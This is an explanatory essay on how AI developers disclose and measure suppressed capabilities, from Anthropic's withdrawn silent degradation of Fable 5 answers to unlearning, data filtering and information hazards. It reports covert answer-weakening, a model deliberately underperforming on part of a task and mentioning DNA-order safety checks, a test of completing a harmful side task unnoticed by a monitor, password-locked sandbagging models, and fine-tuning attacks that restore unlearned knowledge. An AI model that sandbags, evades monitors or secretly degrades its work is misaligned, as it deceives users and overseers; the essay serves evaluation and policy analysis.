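Anthropic wrote that it had introduced "new interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" for requests aimed at frontier LLM development, meaning work on building the most advanced language models. Its examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a model's main training), infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and the design of machine-learning chips. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*,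 both quoted it at the time.

In these cases Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. It would not fall back to another model, and "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Anthropic said it could weaken the answers by altering the prompt before the model received it, or by using steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights. The company estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

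Those small figures reflect a heavy burden on a few customers. If the affected organisations sent average traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, Fable 5 would have weakened its answers to about 30% or more of their requests. They were probably heavier users than average, which would lower the share, but a company that trains models could still have received many weakened answers.

Criticism began on social media within hours of the release on 9 June. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune on 10 June, reported that the company would make the limit visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June Anthropic published a revised system card, in which requests about frontier AI development trigger a classifier and fall back to an Opus model, as requests about cybersecurity do. The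 export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 altogether, when the corrected version had been on sale for about a day.

In a changelog at the start of the revised card, Anthropic lists the sections that changed and states that an earlier version described different safeguards. The changelog does not include the old wording, and the new passage has no estimate of the share of traffic affected. Readers who want the original text must rely on copies other people made. A developer that revises a system card could easily keep the old version online next to the new one.

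### Whether the limit was justified

Anthropic gave two main reasons for limiting this kind of work. It worried about speeding up AI development in general, and in particular about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It also wanted to enforce its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that a technical limit avoids giving an advantage to "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

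Both reasons support a limit, but neither explains why it had to be secret. The usual argument for secrecy is that visible limits are easier to probe. An attacker who sees each block learns which wording failed and, with enough attempts, can work out where the boundary lies. The developer therefore has to draw a visible boundary wider than a hidden one, which blocks more innocent requests. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged something like this tradeoff when announcing the change, warning that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

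The argument has some force, but Anthropic's other filters weaken it. The company made its cybersecurity and biology filters visible from the start, although the potential harm in those fields is more immediate, and the API returns the category of each block. If testers struggled to get past those filters despite the notices, it is not obvious why the limit on AI development needed to be secret. Secrecy also would not have stopped a capable competitor for long, because the limit was described in a public document and a laboratory that suspected it was receiving weakened answers could compare them with another model's. A small research group would find that comparison much harder to afford.

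Lambert, who works on open models, objected mainly to the concealment. He wrote in Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned AI". He found the visible filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them, and he asked why the company had not simply built a classifier to downgrade AI research requests as well. Anthropic did so two days later. Lambert credited the company for changing quickly but said the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

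Other critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while holding others back, so AI would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Making the limit visible does not address Howard's objection. Anthropic would presumably reply that it takes more care than the developers it worries about, but outsiders can't easily check this, and the company admitted that it was uncertain how severe the risk was.

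The system card gives some support to those who saw a commercial motive, since its table of contents refers to the initial version of the limit as "our competitive use safeguards". A company can want to protect both the public and its own position, and one limit may serve both purposes. But a customer will judge a restriction differently if it protects the seller's market share, and Anthropic would have been more convincing if it had admitted both motives in its main explanation.

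The silent limit would also have damaged research, including some that had nothing to do with competing products. A university group might ask Fable 5 to improve a method for training models across many machines, get a mediocre suggestion, run an experiment that fails, and conclude that the idea was poor. If the fallback were visible, the researchers could discard that run or repeat it with another model, but a silent limit leaves no record of which answers were weakened. A group measuring how well Fable 5 does AI research would be even worse off, because it would report the weakened performance as the model's real ability.

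The limit would have raised doubts well beyond the 0.03%, because every model sometimes gives weak answers, and anyone in the field who knew about the limit could reasonably have wondered whether a weak answer was deliberate. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about people using AI in medicine. He imagined the model telling an Alzheimer's researcher that it was "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI side of the work. Anthropic had said that the limit was narrow, and such a researcher would probably never have encountered it, but no user could have confirmed that from the answers.

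On balance, Anthropic had a defensible case for refusing this kind of help, much as it may decline other business, but a weak case for pretending to help. Customers who are refused lose a capability they can look for elsewhere, but those given a deliberately worse answer also lose the time they spend relying on it.

### Whether a line in the system card told the user

Anthropic did disclose the silent limit. The original passage gave the limit's subject, purpose, three possible methods and estimated reach. Willison read it as Anthropic's first announcement of this kind of silent intervention, and he credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it the day after the launch. If Anthropic had left the passage out, the limit might have lasted for months, because it was designed to escape notice.

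The system card disclosed the practice publicly, but few customers will read 319 pages before asking a question, and even one who had could not have known whether a particular answer was weakened. Goldman reports that critics saw a breach of the basic expectation that a tool will either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't. To meet that expectation, a developer has to notify users at the time an answer is weakened, because a general warning is not enough, however prominent.

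The launch post made things worse by listing the other subjects and promising notice for each, which would have led a careful reader to conclude that Fable 5 had no hidden limits. The post also said that Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5 in the 95% of sessions without a fallback. Because the silent limit caused no fallback, sessions with weakened answers would presumably have counted towards that 95%. One sentence in the post disclosing the silent limit would have corrected the impression.

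Anthropic drew heavy criticism for a practice it had voluntarily described, while a company that did the same and published nothing would have drawn none. If disclosure is voluntary, developers therefore have some reason to write less in their system cards. A rule that applied to all developers would remove the advantage of not disclosing. It could simply allow a developer to refuse a request or hand it to a weaker model, provided the developer says so when it does.

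Such a rule would need a boundary, because training shapes every answer a model gives and nobody could attach a notice to each effect. The rule could cover cases in which the developer's system detects a particular kind of request and therefore gives a worse answer than the product otherwise would. This definition includes Fable 5's silent limit but not a model's general reluctance to write violent fiction.

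### Fable 5.2 and the content of a notice

Anthropic has kept the two-product arrangement and narrowed the filters. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. According to Anthropic figures reported by paddo, its cybersecurity filters block 60% fewer harmless requests than before, and its biology filters fire 85% less often on harmless questions. On 9 November the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again a single model. Organisations can apply for Mythos through two expanded schemes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

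The fallback now depends on the subject of the request. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude apps send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5, while API customers must configure their own fallback. Ordinary users also seem to lose less performance than before. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. That 0.7-point gap is much smaller than the five-point gap between the 5.1 models, but the gaps come from different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

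A buyer could still misread the benchmark table on the product page. In the column headed "Fable 5.2", the figures for cybersecurity and protein design belong to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic labels each of them, so the table is accurate, but someone who skims the column will find 76.3% on a cybersecurity test and will not get that performance from Fable 5.2. OpenAI's entry in the same row is for GPT-6 Cyber, while most of its other entries are for GPT-6 Astra, so the row does not compare the two companies' general products. The table would be clearer if it left those Fable 5.2 cells empty and put the Mythos 5.2 scores in their own column.

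The page also doesn't mention AI development. It names safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the difference between the two models is "primarily" in those subjects. A machine-learning engineer can't tell from the page whether requests about training pipelines still fall back to a weaker model, as they did in June. After that episode, a line on the subject would be worth including whether or not they still do.

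The notices themselves could be better too. The June card describes an app notice that names the model that answered and an API refusal that gives the category of the block. Most users would benefit from both, because a biologist who knows only that Opus answered may not guess that the word "virus" was the reason. A useful notice would contain four things:

- that a filter acted, and at what point in the task
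- the broad subject that triggered it
- which model answered, or that none did
- how to report a mistake or apply for vetted access

The developer can do all this without revealing what wording triggered the filter or how close the request came to passing. An attacker would learn from the notice that a request about cybersecurity was blocked, but that would have been fairly clear anyway when they didn't receive an exploit.

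## Abilities suppressed by training, and how to measure what remains

When a developer lifts a filter for a vetted customer, the customer gets the blocked ability at full strength. But if the developer has suppressed an ability through training, it may not know how much of that ability remains.

How much of a suppressed ability remains matters for disclosure. If a model knows how to attack a computer network but refuses to help, anyone who gets past the refusal has a capable assistant, but getting past the refusal achieves little if the model never learned the subject. An ordinary user can't tell these two models apart, because neither gives a useful answer.

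### Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering

In refusal training, the developer teaches a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of such requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for refusing. OpenAI used this method to stop GPT-4o from identifying people by their voices.

Unlearning is meant to weaken the skill itself. The developer trains the model to do badly on text about the unwanted subject, while also training it on other text to preserve its other abilities. One method, representation rerouting, changes the model's internal activations on dangerous text until they no longer resemble the originals.

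Data filtering happens before the model has learned the subject, so a developer that later changes its mind about what to filter may have to repeat a very expensive training run.

Refusal training usually leaves the ability in the weights because it changes how the model responds to requests, not what it has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the idea that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around existing capabilities. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, its long main training run, and refusal training is short by comparison. The model also still needs much of that knowledge to answer harmless questions. For example, a good explanation of how a vaccine works uses some of the same virology as a dangerous answer. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*,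 conclude from earlier studies that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it in pretraining.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

Methods for finding hidden abilities are hard to test because nobody knows in advance which abilities a given model has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got round this by hiding known abilities. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor answers of one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

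On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because each example carries less information. Fine-tuning could also unlock abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

When the examples were often wrong, the method left the model below its full ability, however many examples the researchers used. Rewarding the model for good answers could still recover most of the performance, provided the examples were not too bad to start from. This limitation could become serious for skills beyond those of human experts, because nobody could write good examples of them.

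Greenblatt and colleagues also distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that asks for a professional translation is reasonable, but one that includes a French dictionary isn't, because it supplies the skill being tested. A benchmark score shows only what a model exhibits under one set of prompts, so a low score can't prove that the model lacks the ability.

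### Elicitation and the hidden gap

A thorough attempt to elicit a suppressed ability has five steps:

1. Choose a task and score the released model on it, with the prompts and tools an ordinary user would have.
2. Take away the refusals, usually by testing a helpful-only version of the model.
3. Improve the conditions, with better prompts, worked examples, tools such as a web browser, more computing time and repeated attempts.
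4. Fine-tune the model on the task.
5. Repeat the tests on a similar model whose developer did not suppress the ability, and check that the suppressed model still works normally on other subjects.

The *hidden gap* is the best elicited score minus the score in ordinary use. If a model scores 25% as released and 65% after the most successful attempt to elicit the ability, its hidden gap is 40 percentage points. A small gap can mean that the ability is gone or that the tester didn't try hard enough to elicit it, so the figure means little without a description of what the tester tried.

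Testers should try more than one method, because it is hard to predict which will work best. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could complete a harmful side task without a monitoring system noticing. The success rate was near zero with the standard prompt. Fine-tuning on successful examples raised it somewhat but also made the model decline the side task more often. An automated search for a better prompt raised the success rate to 9.2%. Fine-tuning is often the stronger method, but a tester who stopped there would have underestimated the ability.

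The fifth step includes a comparison because a higher score after elicitation is not, by itself, evidence of suppression. Better prompts may improve any model's exam technique, and fine-tuning may teach it something new.

### How quickly unlearning comes undone

The most systematic test of unlearning comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to remove biology knowledge with both peaceful and dangerous uses. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that used only prompts and six that tampered with the model's weights or internal activations.

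The table shows the original model and five of the eight methods, with scores rounded to whole percentages. The hidden gap uses the better of the two attack scores.

| Unlearning method | Ordinary score | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Hidden gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 5 points |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 47 points |
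| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 40 points |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 33 points |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% | 31 points |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 8 points |

A tester who used only prompts would conclude that representation rerouting works very well, since the best prompt attack added only two points to the model's score. Tampering added 40 points, which brought the model most of the way back to its original score. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. With six of the eight methods, a single step added more than 25 points.

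Tamper Attack Resistance seems to be the exception, but it damaged the model, which scored 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the same pattern in a related Llama model. Retraining restored about 27 and 30 points of accuracy after two unlearning methods that left the model working, but very little after unlearning that wrecked its general behaviour. A developer that reports a small hidden gap should therefore also report whether the model still works.

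The attacks probably uncovered biology the models already knew, because so few examples are unlikely to have taught them the subject. The filtering experiments show that models that have never learned it need far more training to reach a similar level. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) provides further evidence, because fine-tuning on material from one unlearned subject, such as biology, also brought back knowledge of another, cybersecurity.

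These experiments used small models and mostly tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to do harm. The results may not carry over exactly to the largest models. But they are a good reason to be sceptical when a developer reports that a model has unlearned something after testing it only with prompts.

Relying on prompt tests alone is risky even for a closed model, whose users can't alter the weights. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning recovered at least as much suppressed ability as the best prompt attack on 64 of their 65 test models. It also matched or beat the UK AI Security Institute's private prompt attacks on 60 of the 65. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to estimate cautiously what a future jailbreak might achieve.

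### Keeping the knowledge out

Data filtering holds up much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They filtered the data by removing documents that a keyword list flagged as possibly containing the unwanted biology, which made up 8.4% of the main training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Compared with the ordinary model, the filtered models did much worse on the WMDP-Bio questions and about as well on other subjects.

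The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the missing subject. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. The models also still lacked the knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid representation rerouting. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove some safeguards by accident. *Beyond Forgetting* did not find this effect with its own unlearning methods, so the risk seems to depend on the method.

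Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of only about 30. Filtering had a larger effect on bigger models, which is encouraging, although all the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

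A filtered model can still use knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool might find such a passage itself. Adding representation rerouting prevented the models from using supplied passages in this way, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Developers who report tests of a filtered model should therefore say whether it had access to documents.

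The figure of 10,000 steps can make filtering seem more durable than it is in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. This estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to train on, which can cost more than the computing. The makers of the WMDP datasets and tests reported spending more than $200,000 on them.

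Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on protein language models, for which data is easier to get. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict things like the effect of a mutation. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with viral proteins filtered out of the data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost $47 to $79 in the most expensive case.

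Enabling an ability that was suppressed by filtering the training data takes at least computing power and the missing data, and a developer should report these two requirements separately. The filter can be a serious obstacle if the missing data is scarce, but almost none if anyone can download it.

Developers have published little about how they filter their training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering out harmful content. None said precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

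### Open weights and the test of gpt-oss

Anyone with suitable hardware can retrain an open-weight model or run it without the developer's filters, and the developer can't recall the copies. The cost of enabling a suppressed ability is then whatever the user has to spend on making these changes. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand such changes, notes that cheaper techniques have made tampering more accessible and that the best open models trail closed ones by only several months.

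Before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model family, in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger version to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what an attacker could achieve with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

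A further round of training easily brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero, and with some tuning the model kept its general abilities. The effect was clearest on a set of written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, where the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser.

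The hidden gap was much smaller in cybersecurity. The released model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Fine-tuning on 264 practice challenges improved its results on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Every version scored zero on simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. Developers should report the hidden gap separately for each subject, because a single figure for the whole model would have concealed this difference.

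OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss. To see whether this made a difference, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. The two did about equally well on biology. If OpenAI had announced only the reduction, readers would probably have assumed that gpt-oss knew less biology.

The researchers acknowledge that their specialist training data was fairly small, that their tools were basic, and that they did not try restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out, which might have raised the scores further. They also acknowledge that they compared their retrained model with other companies' open models as released, and so underestimated what those models could do in the worst case.

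OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group concluded from the tests that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability, the company's threshold for serious concern, in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI kept the retrained versions private. The finding applies to one model in the summer of 2025, and by June 2026 Mythos 5 could turn Firefox crashes into working exploits in most attempts. If an open model reached that level, it would not be reassuring to find that retraining revealed little extra cybersecurity ability, because the model would already be dangerous without retraining.

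### What no successes in 50 trials proves

A model that occasionally succeeds at a dangerous task could easily fail 50 times in a row, so a developer whose model fails all 50 attempts doesn't have enough evidence to report that it can't do the task.

If the true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. Statisticians usually treat a rate as compatible with the result if that chance is at least 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05 gives 5.8% as the highest compatible rate. A shortcut is the 3/*n* rule, which says that after *n* trials without a success, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by *n*. For 50 trials this gives 6%. A developer needs about 300 trials without a success to lower the limit to 1%.

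A 6% success rate can be serious if an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Wallace and colleagues similarly estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker might make that many attempts while searching public code offline, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

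The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If all 50 use the same badly worded prompt, they may all fail for the same reason, and the developer learns little more than it would from one trial.

The 6% limit applies only to the conditions of the test, and stronger elicitation might still succeed. The released gpt-oss always refused the biological threat questions, so it would have scored zero however often OpenAI repeated them. More trials would have lowered the upper limit on its success rate without measuring what it could do if it didn't refuse. A developer should therefore improve its elicitation before it adds more repetitions.

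### The helpful-only version of Mythos 5

Even a helpful-only version may not show everything a model can do. Anthropic used one for much of its testing of Mythos 5 on chemical and biological weapons, and the system card describes two weaknesses in the evidence.

The helpful-only version was a snapshot saved before training had finished. Anthropic used it for expert red teaming, trials of how much the model helped people plan an attack, and automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final Mythos 5 for some other tests, including automated ones related to new weapons. Anthropic says in a footnote to the card that it "did not directly compare performance" between the two versions, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

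That expectation is reasonable, but Anthropic could have checked it by running both versions on biology questions that neither would refuse. Anthropic already treated Mythos 5 as able to give significant help with known weapons, so a slightly low score there would not have changed that conclusion. But it judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new weapons, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. A small difference between snapshots could matter when a result is that close to a threshold.

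The helpful-only version also kept some of the caution that training was supposed to remove. Anthropic sampled 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version. Another model, Mythos Preview, scored them for refusals, deliberate errors and low effort, and a researcher reviewed the nine with the highest scores. In six, the helpful-only model wrote in its reasoning that it might refuse, then did the task anyway. In two, it wrote that it would not try very hard on part of a task to get around the safety checks on synthetic DNA orders. In the last, a model passed up an unfair way to improve its score.

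Anthropic found no case in which this hesitation led to a refusal or to materially worse work. It acknowledged that the behaviour added some uncertainty but thought a significant effect unlikely. Eight cases in 1,700 is about 0.5%, which supports that view. However, if a model did slightly worse work without leaving any sign of it in the transcript, the grader could easily have missed it.

Fine-tuning the helpful-only version on good examples would have been a stronger check, since Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of a hidden skill that way. Without that test, a helpful-only score is better evidence than the score of a model that refuses, but it is still a lower limit on what the model can do.

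It is also useful to report results for both versions side by side, as Anthropic does for a test of harmful influence campaigns in its system card for Claude Opus 5. The fully trained model refused, and the helpful-only version performed well below the level needed to run such an operation by itself. The second result shows that the refusals weren't masking an ability to run a campaign without help, which readers couldn't have learned from the refusals alone.

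### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has also tried to make a model worse at hacking instead of only blocking requests. In its 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that the model's cybersecurity abilities were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview. It added that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to reduce them more than the model's other abilities.

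The announcement shows that Anthropic considered the abilities worth reducing and made some attempt to reduce them, but not whether the attempt succeeded. It doesn't describe the method or give scores from before and after, and the word "experimented" doesn't make clear whether the released weights include the result.

The comparison with Mythos Preview doesn't show whether the intervention selectively reduced Opus 4.7's hacking ability, because Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the less broadly capable model. A generally weaker model would probably be worse at hacking even if nobody had tried to make it so. It would be more informative to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy from before the intervention, or with a model of similar programming ability that had not undergone it. If programming scores stayed the same while hacking scores fell, readers could conclude that the reduction was selective.

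It would take a recovery test to know whether Opus 4.7's cybersecurity skill was gone or just hidden. Anthropic evidently did not rely on training alone to limit the skill, since it released the model with filters that block high-risk cybersecurity requests. The weights are also closed, so a customer can't retrain the model to restore the skill. This lowers the immediate danger, but someone could still steal the weights or find a jailbreak that brings back part of the skill.

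A security firm choosing between Opus 4.7 and a competitor would also want to know whether Anthropic had blocked a skill with a filter or trained it out of the weights. Anthropic invited security professionals to apply to its Cyber Verification Program if they wanted to use Opus 4.7 for work such as penetration testing, in which they attack a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic can lift a filter for a vetted customer, but it can't restore a skill it has trained out without giving that customer a different model.

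### What to disclose about a suppressed ability

A useful disclosure would cover five things, and most developers could fit them into a paragraph for each dangerous subject.

| Item | A statement that tells readers little | A statement they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Method of suppression | Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer reduced the ability in training | It used refusal training, unlearning or data filtering, and the released weights include the result |
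| Strongest recovery attempt | Experts tested the model | Testers removed the refusals, supplied a browser and fine-tuned the model on the subject |
| Result | The model performed poorly | The score rose from 26% to 66%, compared with 70% before suppression |
| Effort spent | Recovery would be difficult | The attempt took a stated amount of computing, specialist data and staff time |
| Remaining uncertainty | No test is perfect | Testers used an earlier snapshot, ran 50 trials and did not try restoring the filtered documents |

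Developers should disclose how they suppressed an ability, because the method gives readers some idea of how long the suppression will last. Readers should assume that the ability is still there if the developer relied on refusal training. If the developer filtered the training data instead, they can ask how easily an attacker could get the missing material.

Developers can disclose all of this without publishing instructions for reproducing it. Wallace and colleagues described their approach in general terms and withheld the retrained weights. They judged that the benefit of openness outweighed the small amount of help an attacker might get. A developer can similarly disclose that it fine-tuned a model on specialist data without publishing the data or the training settings.

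A developer should also date the result, because computing gets cheaper and attackers find better methods. A recovery that costs a million dollars one year may cost much less the next. The developer can respond by adding a filter or withdrawing the product if the model is closed, but not once it has published the weights, so it should complete its strongest recovery attempt before publishing them.

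## When telling people about a capability is itself dangerous

OpenAI published the results of its gpt-oss retraining test because it thought they would give attackers little help. Developers can't always assume this about their own results. A developer who reports that a model can write working exploits warns software maintainers, but also tells criminals what kind of model to steal, copy or jailbreak.

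*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom catalogues these risks but deliberately does not weigh them against the benefits of openness, so calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether a developer should publish it.

### Methods, possibilities and weak safeguards

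One of the three kinds of information hazard that matter most for disabled capabilities is revealing a method, such as the wording of a jailbreak or the training settings that undo unlearning. Bostrom calls this a data hazard, and his examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.

A developer can also do harm by drawing attention to a possibility. Bostrom points out that someone who wants to cause damage faces "a vast search task" in choosing among countless ways to try. A warning can shorten that search, even if every fact in it is already public. Sometimes a skilled person needs only a general idea, or proof that something can be done.

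Finally, a disclosure can expose a weakness in a safeguard. Suppose a system card reported that a filter often misses requests spread over a long conversation. An attacker could learn from that sentence how to evade the filter, even though the sentence contains no knowledge of biology or hacking. This fits what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, in which information makes an opponent stronger.

Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices one may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A system card that omits one of the usual subjects might similarly draw attention to it. Developers can avoid this by using the same headings for every model, even when they have nothing to report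 under some of them.

### Trade secrets and embarrassment

Developers also withhold information to protect trade secrets or avoid embarrassment, and they can justify this by calling the information "security-sensitive." They could apply that label to a jailbreak, an efficient training method, or a failed safety test. Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards includes intellectual property hazards and embarrassment hazards, but these mainly threaten the company, not the public.

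It helps to ask what would be harmed if the information got out. If it is the company's market position, a delay or a confidential report will usually protect it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers share details of how their internal models relate to their public ones with auditors and regulators first, and with the public a little later.

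Embarrassment is a much weaker reason to withhold information, although fear of it can discourage people from raising or investigating problems. Bostrom cites a study that found that publishing detailed transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee seemed to discourage dissent and lower the quality of debate. Charnock and colleagues worry that developers who must publish unflattering findings may stop looking for them. These concerns are a good reason to keep drafts and meeting notes private, but not to hide a test result from a regulator.

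A developer that leaves something out of a disclosure should say whether it is protecting the public or a trade secret. Few companies would admit that they were avoiding embarrassment, so they would have to defend the omission on one of those two grounds.

### Five levels of detail

A developer can describe a disabled capability at any of five levels of detail, rather than publishing everything or nothing.

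| Level | Example | Help to an attacker | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model has abilities that the developer has disabled | Almost none | Everyone |
| Domain | They include breaking into computer systems | Usually little | Everyone, especially users and the public |
| Strength | The model wrote a working exploit in most attempts at a stated test | Some, because it suggests whether an attack is worth the effort | Buyers, regulators and the public |
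| Conditions | The ability appears with certain tools, or when a request takes a form that the filter misses | A lot | Evaluators and regulators |
| Access | The exact prompt, stolen credentials or training recipe | Nearly everything | Evaluators who need to repeat the test |

For most capabilities, disclosure quickly becomes more useful for oversight over the first three levels, but it becomes more dangerous mainly over the last two. A legislator who knows that a model can break into computers, and roughly how well, can already decide whether the subject needs attention. The exact prompt wouldn't help with that decision, but an evaluator needs it to check the developer's result.

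Applying the levels takes some judgement. If a model found an entirely new way to cause harm, naming the domain precisely might reveal most of the secret, so the developer should use a broad term such as "biology". Some information about conditions and access is harmless, such as how a security firm can apply for a vetted account. A buyer also needs to know which settings its own administrators control.

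### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer finds that its model can take over water pump controllers, which its filters normally block. The numbers here are invented. A successful attack would cost $100 million. If the developer publishes nothing, there is a 4% chance that someone attacks this year. Any attack would succeed because the waterworks are unprepared.

If the developer names the domain, the chance of an attack rises to 5%, but the waterworks take precautions that would stop half of all attacks. If the developer also publishes the kind of request that the filter misses, the chance rises to 12%. The waterworks can do very little with that detail because they don't run the filter.

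| What the developer publishes | Chance of an attack | Share of attacks stopped | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 0% | $4 million |
| The domain | 5% | 50% | $2.5 million |
| The domain and the conditions | 12% | 55% | $5.4 million |

The expected loss is the chance of an attack, times the share of attacks that succeed, times $100 million. Publishing the domain reduces this loss by $1.5 million, but publishing the conditions as well adds $2.9 million, which makes the loss higher than if the developer had disclosed nothing.

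The best choice depends on these assumptions. Publishing the domain is worthwhile only if the waterworks can stop more than 20% of attacks. If attackers already knew the conditions, the chance of an attack would be 12% whatever the developer published. The expected loss would be $12 million if the developer published nothing, $6 million if it published only the domain, and $5.4 million if it published both the domain and the conditions, so publishing everything would be best.

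### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI faced a choice of this kind in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage in fairly convincing prose. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a paper, some samples and a small version of the model, but held back the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters. It released bigger versions in May and August and the largest in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

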